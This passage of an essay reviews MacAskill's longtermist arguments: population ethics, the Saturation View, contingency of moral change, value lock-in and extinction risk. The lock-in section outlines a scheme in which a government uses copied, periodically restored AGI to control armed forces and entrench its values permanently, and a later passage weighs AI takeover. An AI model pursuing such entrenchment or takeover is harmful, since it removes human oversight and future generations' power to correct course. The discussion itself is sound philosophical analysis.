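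MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a public statement that the repugnant conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory that implies it. The statement doesn't endorse the total view, but Plant worries that readers will see it as a sign of grudging consensus for that view, which many philosophers still think is not worth considering. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) is unmoved by the signatories. He is surer that Z is worse than A than he is of any step in the argument, so he would refuse the first switch from A, even without knowing which step is mistaken. That is a reasonable way to treat a proof with an unbelievable conclusion, though it gives him no general rule for other choices.

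### Why uncertainty leads to a low critical level

MacAskill isn't certain of the total view, so he gives some weight to its rivals. He relies on work by Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who weigh what each theory says by how likely it is to be true. Suppose someone has 80% confidence in the total view and 20% in a view with a critical level of 10. The expected value of adding a person with wellbeing w is then:

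0.8 × w + 0.2 × (w − 10) = w − 2

This person should act as though the critical level were 2. MacAskill therefore ends up with a low but positive critical level. Plant notes that this differs little from the total view in practice. A high critical level, however, would considerably weaken the case for longtermism.

Vinding objects that the calculation leaves out views on which the suffering in new lives counts but the happiness does not. If someone splits their confidence equally between such a view and the total view, the suffering counts in full and the happiness counts for half. A future would then need more than twice as much happiness as suffering to be worth having.

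### Whether the future will be good

If adding people is good only when their lives are good, it matters how well people's lives go, and chapter 9 collects evidence on this. Researchers have asked people to rate their lives, and separately asked where on the scale life stops being worth living. Together the answers suggest that between 5% and 10% of people fall below that point. In another study, researchers asked people at random moments whether they would skip what they were doing if they could. By this measure, about 12% had more bad experience than good. In an American survey, 40% of respondents said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 16% said more suffering, and 44% said about equal amounts; 9% wished they had never been born.

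These studies are fairly consistent evidence that most people's lives are worth living to them, but weaker evidence that the world as a whole is good. As Vinding says, people may judge their own pleasures worth their own pains, but this doesn't show that one person's pleasures can make up for another's torture. He also cites a small survey of 99 people, about 45% of whom said they would refuse a minute of extreme suffering no matter how much happiness they got in return.

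Including animals makes the overall picture worse. MacAskill thinks many farmed animals suffer so much that it would be better if they had never lived, and they greatly outnumber us. How much they count depends on how we compare a chicken with a person. If we go by numbers of neurons, humanity far outweighs farmed animals. He also finds it plausible, though uncertain, that most wild animals have bad lives. If they do, it has been good for wild animals that people took over their habitats and reduced their numbers.

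His optimism rests mainly on an argument about motives. People often produce good things because they are good, but rarely produce bad things because they are bad. Sadists exist, but most harm is a means to something else or a result of indifference. So as people gain more power to get what they want, they should be much more likely to create something close to the best possible world than something close to the worst. MacAskill accepts that the worst world might be more bad than the best one is good, but judges that the difference in likelihood makes up for this.

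The argument gives good reason to doubt that people will deliberately create hells, but it is less reassuring about suffering caused as a side effect. No one set up factory farms to make chickens suffer, yet the suffering is enormous, and a richer civilisation could cause much more without intending to. MacAskill's conclusion that the future is good on balance therefore also depends on people coming to care about the victims of such side effects.

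### The Saturation View

In April 2026 MacAskill published a theory, developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, that drops one of the total view's central assumptions, that a life adds its full wellbeing however many similar lives there are. The draft, *The Saturation View* (2026), released by the research organisation Forethought, begins by comparing two worlds of equal size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Homogeneity has more total wellbeing, a higher average and perfect equality, so it is better according to nearly every existing theory. MacAskill thinks Variety is better. He points out that few of us would want to live for ever by repeating our best moment, even if we never got bored.

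A reader's comment under Forethought's summary of *The Saturation View* suggests another explanation. People who met only copies of themselves would have dull lives and no real friendships, so we may prefer Variety only because its inhabitants are better off. MacAskill stipulates that they are not, but our intuitions don't always reflect such stipulations.

The theory imagines all possible kinds of experience laid out in a space, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds to the total wellbeing at its own location and nearby. The value of a region rises with that total, but ever more slowly, and never passes a ceiling. The draft illustrates this with a simple function:

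value of a region = x ÷ (x + 1)

Here x is the wellbeing in the region. If we ignore the spread to neighbouring regions, six units in one region are worth 6/7, or about 0.86. Three units in each of two distant regions are worth 0.75 + 0.75, or 1.5. A billion units in one region are worth less than 1. Bad experiences work the same way in the default version, and the value of the world is the sum for good experiences minus the sum for bad ones.

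This gives Variety its advantage, and MacAskill uses the same structure on three older problems. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, he assumes that barely good experiences can fill only a small part of the space, so the value of a world made up of them is capped well below that of utopia. He defends this assumption partly by the results it gives, which is close to assuming the conclusion. He also argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good form. This argument is more persuasive, but it doesn't rule out a vast population of people whose great joys only just outweigh their great sufferings. The theory can rank such a world above utopia, and MacAskill says he doesn't find this repugnant.

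The ceiling also limits the value of gambles. On the total view, a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any guaranteed good. If total value has a maximum and a guaranteed outcome already reaches half of it, a gamble that yields nothing if it fails can't be better when its chance of success is below 50%. The last problem is that the total value of an infinite world may be infinite or undefined. The new theory gives every such world a finite value. But in its simplest version, nothing we do can raise the value of an infinite universe that already contains every kind of experience infinitely many times. MacAskill leans towards a more complicated version that uses infinitesimal differences to break ties.

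MacAskill considers very bad worlds the strongest objection. Suppose a region contains 999 units of suffering, so that its badness is 0.999. Adding 1,000 more units raises its badness only to 0.9995, while adding a single barely good experience of a new kind, with wellbeing 0.001, adds about 0.001 of goodness. Creating both therefore improves the world, though it more than doubles the suffering. MacAskill calls this the problem of cheap suffering. Setting the ceiling on badness astronomically high makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it, and he argues that every theory with a limit on badness has a similar problem if it maximises expected value. If badness has no limit, tiny risks of vast suffering dominate every choice again.

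Any view that values variety has other problems. The worth of a new life can depend on whether similar people lived in ancient Egypt or live in a distant galaxy. Some people in Variety are also worse off than they would be in Homogeneity, while nobody is better off. *The Reified Referent* (2026), a critical response to the draft, denies that a change can make a world better if it benefits no individual. In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill answers that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must reject that principle too. He adds that the saturation view is meant only as an alternative for people who dislike the total view's implications, not as a better view.

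Arguments based on the number of future people still hold at the scale the book mostly discusses. The draft suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies, or about 10³⁶, to reach half of a region's possible value. By comparison, 80 trillion lives are so few that each would count almost in full, and extinction would be nearly as great a loss as on the total view. At 10⁴⁰ near-copies, however, the region would have 99.99% of its possible value, and doubling their number would add less than 0.01%. So the theory mainly weakens arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous population. It also raises the standard for a good future, because even a galaxy full of joyful people would achieve only a small part of the possible value if all their lives were of broadly human kinds.

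## Whether present choices can shape the far future

Even if trillions of future lives would be worth having, longtermism has no practical implications unless we can foreseeably affect them. MacAskill describes two ways to do so. One is to prevent human extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and so increase the amount of future life. The other is trajectory change, a lasting change in how good civilisation is while it survives. The philosopher Nick Beckstead coined the term in 2013 for any very long-lasting change in the world's value, but MacAskill uses it only for changes in civilisation's quality, not its duration.

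### Significance, persistence and contingency

In Chapter 2, MacAskill judges the long-term value of an action by the significance, persistence and contingency of what it brings about. Significance is how much value the result adds at any one time, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how far it depends on the action. About 12,000 years ago, hunters probably killed off the glyptodonts, large relatives of the armadillo. Their extinction may last forever, but MacAskill guesses that it wasn't very contingent, because other hunters would have killed them off later. *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent, because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë hadn't.

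MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turn this into a formula. If an action makes something last longer by ΔT, for a total of T, and so adds value ΔV, then:

significance × persistence × contingency = (ΔV ÷ ΔT) × T × (ΔT ÷ T) = ΔV

Suppose an institution could do 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of good in four successive centuries. Without our help it would exist only in the second and third, and with our help it exists in all four. The two added centuries are worth 1 + 8 = 9 units, so significance, their average value, is 4.5. Persistence is 4, the number of centuries the institution lasts with our help, and contingency is 0.5, the share of those centuries that depend on our help. Multiplying the three gives 9, the value of the two added centuries. We can't use the formula to find out what would have happened without our help, but we can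 use it to avoid taking credit for all four centuries.

### Whether abolition was inevitable

*What We Owe the Future* uses the abolition of slavery as its main historical case for contingency. MacAskill argues that abolition was not bound to happen, and he gives much of the credit to a small group of Quakers, including the eighteenth-century campaigner Benjamin Lay. The book quotes the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who calls the British antislavery movement "a historical accident". The historian David Eltis thinks that once Europeans accepted equal rights, logical consistency pushed them towards abolition. MacAskill replies that societies can be inconsistent for a very long time, as when people are outraged by cruelty to dogs but accept factory farms. His reply shows that pressure for consistency can work slowly, but it doesn't show that slavery would have lasted indefinitely despite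 that pressure.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill credits moral campaigners with what revolution, war and payments to slaveholders achieved. The book singles out Lay and never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian Revolution. MacAskill does say that a full account would cover resistance by enslaved people, and that he chose the hardest part of the story to explain. In the book's online *End Notes*, he adds that that revolution and the rebellions in Demerara and Jamaica did much to advance abolition in Britain.

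Schliesser is right that the main text gives a lopsided picture, which matters because MacAskill presents Lay as a model for reformers. It is less clear what this implies about how contingent abolition was. The Haitian Revolution could have failed, so abolition may have depended on chance in Haiti too. But if several independent forces were working against slavery, abolition is less likely to have depended entirely on a few Quakers.

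Plant doubts that moral change is very contingent. He says people tend to arrive at the same moral ideas at around the same time, and that somebody else would have made the case for animal rights if Peter Singer had not. He supposes, generously, that the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner than it would otherwise have ended. That would be a magnificent achievement, but 300 years is brief on a scale of a million years, giving a contingency of 300 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0003.

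This calculation assumes that slavery would have ended anyway. If there was even a 1% chance that it would otherwise have lasted the full million years, the abolitionists prevented an expected 10,000 years of slavery, over thirty times as much as Plant allows. Nobody can measure that chance, but it is tiny unless something can make a society's values permanent. In that case, even a 300-year delay in abolition might matter enormously, because a world that still had slavery when its values became fixed might keep it.

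### Value lock-in

MacAskill uses "value lock-in" for an event that makes one system of values persist for an extremely long time. He compares society to molten glass, which we can still shape but which may soon set. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, could cause lock-in. Even the most powerful rulers have died, and their successors have had other ideas, but an AGI is software, so it can make exact copies of itself, keep backups and move to new machines. Whoever controlled it could use it to pursue their goals indefinitely. If nobody controlled it, its own values might persist instead.

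The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that immortality isn't enough to lock in values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values change. Immortality doesn't guarantee world domination either, since immortal beings could go on competing with one another. MacAskill wants institutions that can limit competition between cultures while humanity works out what it values, but Hanson fears that a power strong enough to do this might itself fix values in place. MacAskill recognises a version of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox: we may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

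MacAskill gives a fuller account of how values could last in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He builds on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), who argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that institutions based on AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Suppose that one government dominates the world and wants to preserve its constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and enforce it.
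2. It puts the AGI in charge of the army and police, which by then consist of machines designed to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. It restarts the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goals.

The last step is a good answer to Hanson's point about changing values, because no nation has ever been able to bring back its founders and ask what they meant. But the plan works only if people can give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, and if a government is secure enough to carry it out.

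MacAskill thinks that rulers could build up this security gradually. A government that is safe for ten years could use that time to make itself safe for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. It would take 17 such periods to pass a million years. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving all 17 would be only about 17%, but at 99% it would be 84%. The argument therefore depends on rulers becoming extremely good at keeping power. MacAskill gives reasons to expect this, including better prediction, the lack of outside rivals and citizens designed to be loyal.

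### Whether this is an unusual time

Plant suspects special pleading, since people always think their own time is special. He adds that MacAskill has argued against the idea that we live at the "hinge of history". In the notes to the book, MacAskill says that he rejected only the claim that this is the most influential time ever, and that the case for it being enormously influential is very strong.

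The book's evidence that present choices can shape the far future is mostly about economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would be 10⁸⁶ times larger, but there are fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms within 10,000 light years of Earth. Such growth almost certainly has to stop, so periods of rapid change can make up only a small part of a long history. This is a good argument that the next few thousand years are unusual, but it doesn't single out the present century.

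By 2025 MacAskill based his case mainly on AGI. In 2022 he had given a 30% chance that economic growth would speed up this century and a 35% chance that it would slide towards stagnation. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* he says advanced AI would more likely than not set off explosive growth. He also expects about a third of the variance in how good the future might be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This gives Plant a specific reason why our time might differ from earlier ones, but it makes the case depend on forecasts about AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median date of 2040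 for full automation.

### Extinction and collapse

The book regards engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with ours, as the gravest extinction threats. The notes give MacAskill's estimates from 2022, before the release of GPT-4. He stressed that they were extremely uncertain and expected to disagree with several by the time the book came out.

| Event before 2100 | MacAskill's estimate in 2022 |
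|---|---|
| Value lock-in | over 10% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | about 3% |
| Return to preindustrial technology | about 1% |
| End of civilisation from other causes | 0.1% to 1% |

MacAskill put the chance of a collapse to preindustrial levels at no more than 1%, and thought that civilisation would recover from one at least 95% of the time. The risk of a permanent collapse was therefore at most 1% × 5%, or one in 2,000. He thought the chance of recovery would fall below 90% if we had already burned the easily accessible fossil fuels.

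MacAskill has since argued that preventing extinction would do less for the far future than it seems. If we died out, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation on Earth, and there is about a 50% chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, there is only a 25% chance that the region would stay empty. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less.

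An AI takeover might not end civilisation, because the AI systems would probably go on to build one of their own. We can regard this as a disaster for the far future only if we judge that their civilisation would be worse than ours. Anyone who makes that judgement can't also hold that the long-term quality of a civilisation is always unpredictable, but they may still reasonably doubt that we can predict the effects of smaller changes.

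### From survival to a better future

In the 2022 notes, MacAskill expected the future to be less than 1% as good as the best we could achieve, so he thought trajectory changes had over 100 times as much potential upside as preventing extinction. In *Better Futures*, a partly co-written series of essays, MacAskill (2025) develops this into the view that the quality of the future matters as much as survival. In the series' simple model, the expected value of the future is roughly the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we do.

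If we have a 90% chance of surviving, and would reach 10% of the best possible value if we did, the expected value of the future is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 0.10, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 0.18. This comparison doesn't account for how hard each would be. We know roughly how to prevent a pandemic, but nobody knows how to double the value of the next million years. MacAskill acknowledges this uncertainty in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, where he expects many of his own proposals to prove misguided or even harmful.

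Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, argues against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that, when trying to do good impartially, we should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make all future civilisation 5% worse by locking in more authoritarian rule. If a good future is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100, or 99, and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Under Bostrom's rule, we should accept the government even though refusing it has the higher expected value.

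The rule would still work if nearly all likely futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, because then only catastrophes would matter much. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, partly because groups with different values might divide up the resources of space, which would leave the future somewhere in between. A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* suggests that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would reduce the future's value by over 90%, so they would count as existential catastrophes anyway. If so, the disagreement is partly about words, though it still matters for smaller losses like the 5% in the example. MacAskill and Assadi would prioritize any event where our decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%.

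### What remains without the total view

Someone who rejects the total view because they are neutral about adding happy people still has more reason to pursue trajectory changes than to prevent extinction. But neutrality removes much of the upside that *Better Futures* describes. The series holds that on most plausible views, even a common-sense utopia, such as a hundred billion happy and free people, would miss almost all of the possible value. If further happy lives add nothing, filling other galaxies with them is no improvement, and that utopia may already be close to the best future. The remaining reason to pursue trajectory changes is mainly to prevent terrible futures. This reason is weaker for someone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, because a different regime would soon lead to different people being born. Such a person could still object to creating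 lives not worth living.

### Where the priorities would differ

Most of the book's recommendations would also help people alive today. MacAskill writes that air pollution from fossil fuels kills about 3.6 million people a year, and that the health benefits alone justify a rapid move to clean energy. The same is true of AI safety. A 3% chance of an AI takeover that kills all eight billion people would mean 240 million expected deaths. A takeover might kill far fewer people, but even a tenth of that figure would justify a large effort. Plant concludes that short-term and long-term priorities hardly differ, especially because MacAskill recommends actions that look good on many different views.

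This is right about which problems to work on, but not about how much to spend. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves eight people alive today in expectation. Lloyd's figure for saving a life by preventing malaria is $3,500, so someone who counts only present people should pay up to $28,000 for that reduction in risk. Someone who also counts 80 trillion future lives equally should pay up to about $280 million. Governments spend so little on some of these risks that both people might support the next project, but they would disagree about when to stop.

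Which climate policy someone should choose can depend on how far ahead they look. The usual method treats a tonne of methane as equivalent to 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which MacAskill says reflects its effect on temperature after 40 years. After 100 years the figure is 7.5, because methane leaves the air in about twelve years while some carbon dioxide stays for hundreds of thousands of years. Given a choice between preventing one tonne of methane and 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide, someone concerned with the next few decades should prevent the methane, and a longtermist should prevent the carbon dioxide.

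The sharpest conflicts would come from lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi suggest slowing the development of AGI to allow more time for deliberation, temporarily banning claims on resources in space, and requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically. Delaying AGI could lead to more deaths if it would have brought better medicine, and people who are old or ill now would lose most. Someone who puts the present first might also accept a permanent world government that kept everyone living today safe and prosperous, but a longtermist would have strong reason to insist that later generations be able to change it.
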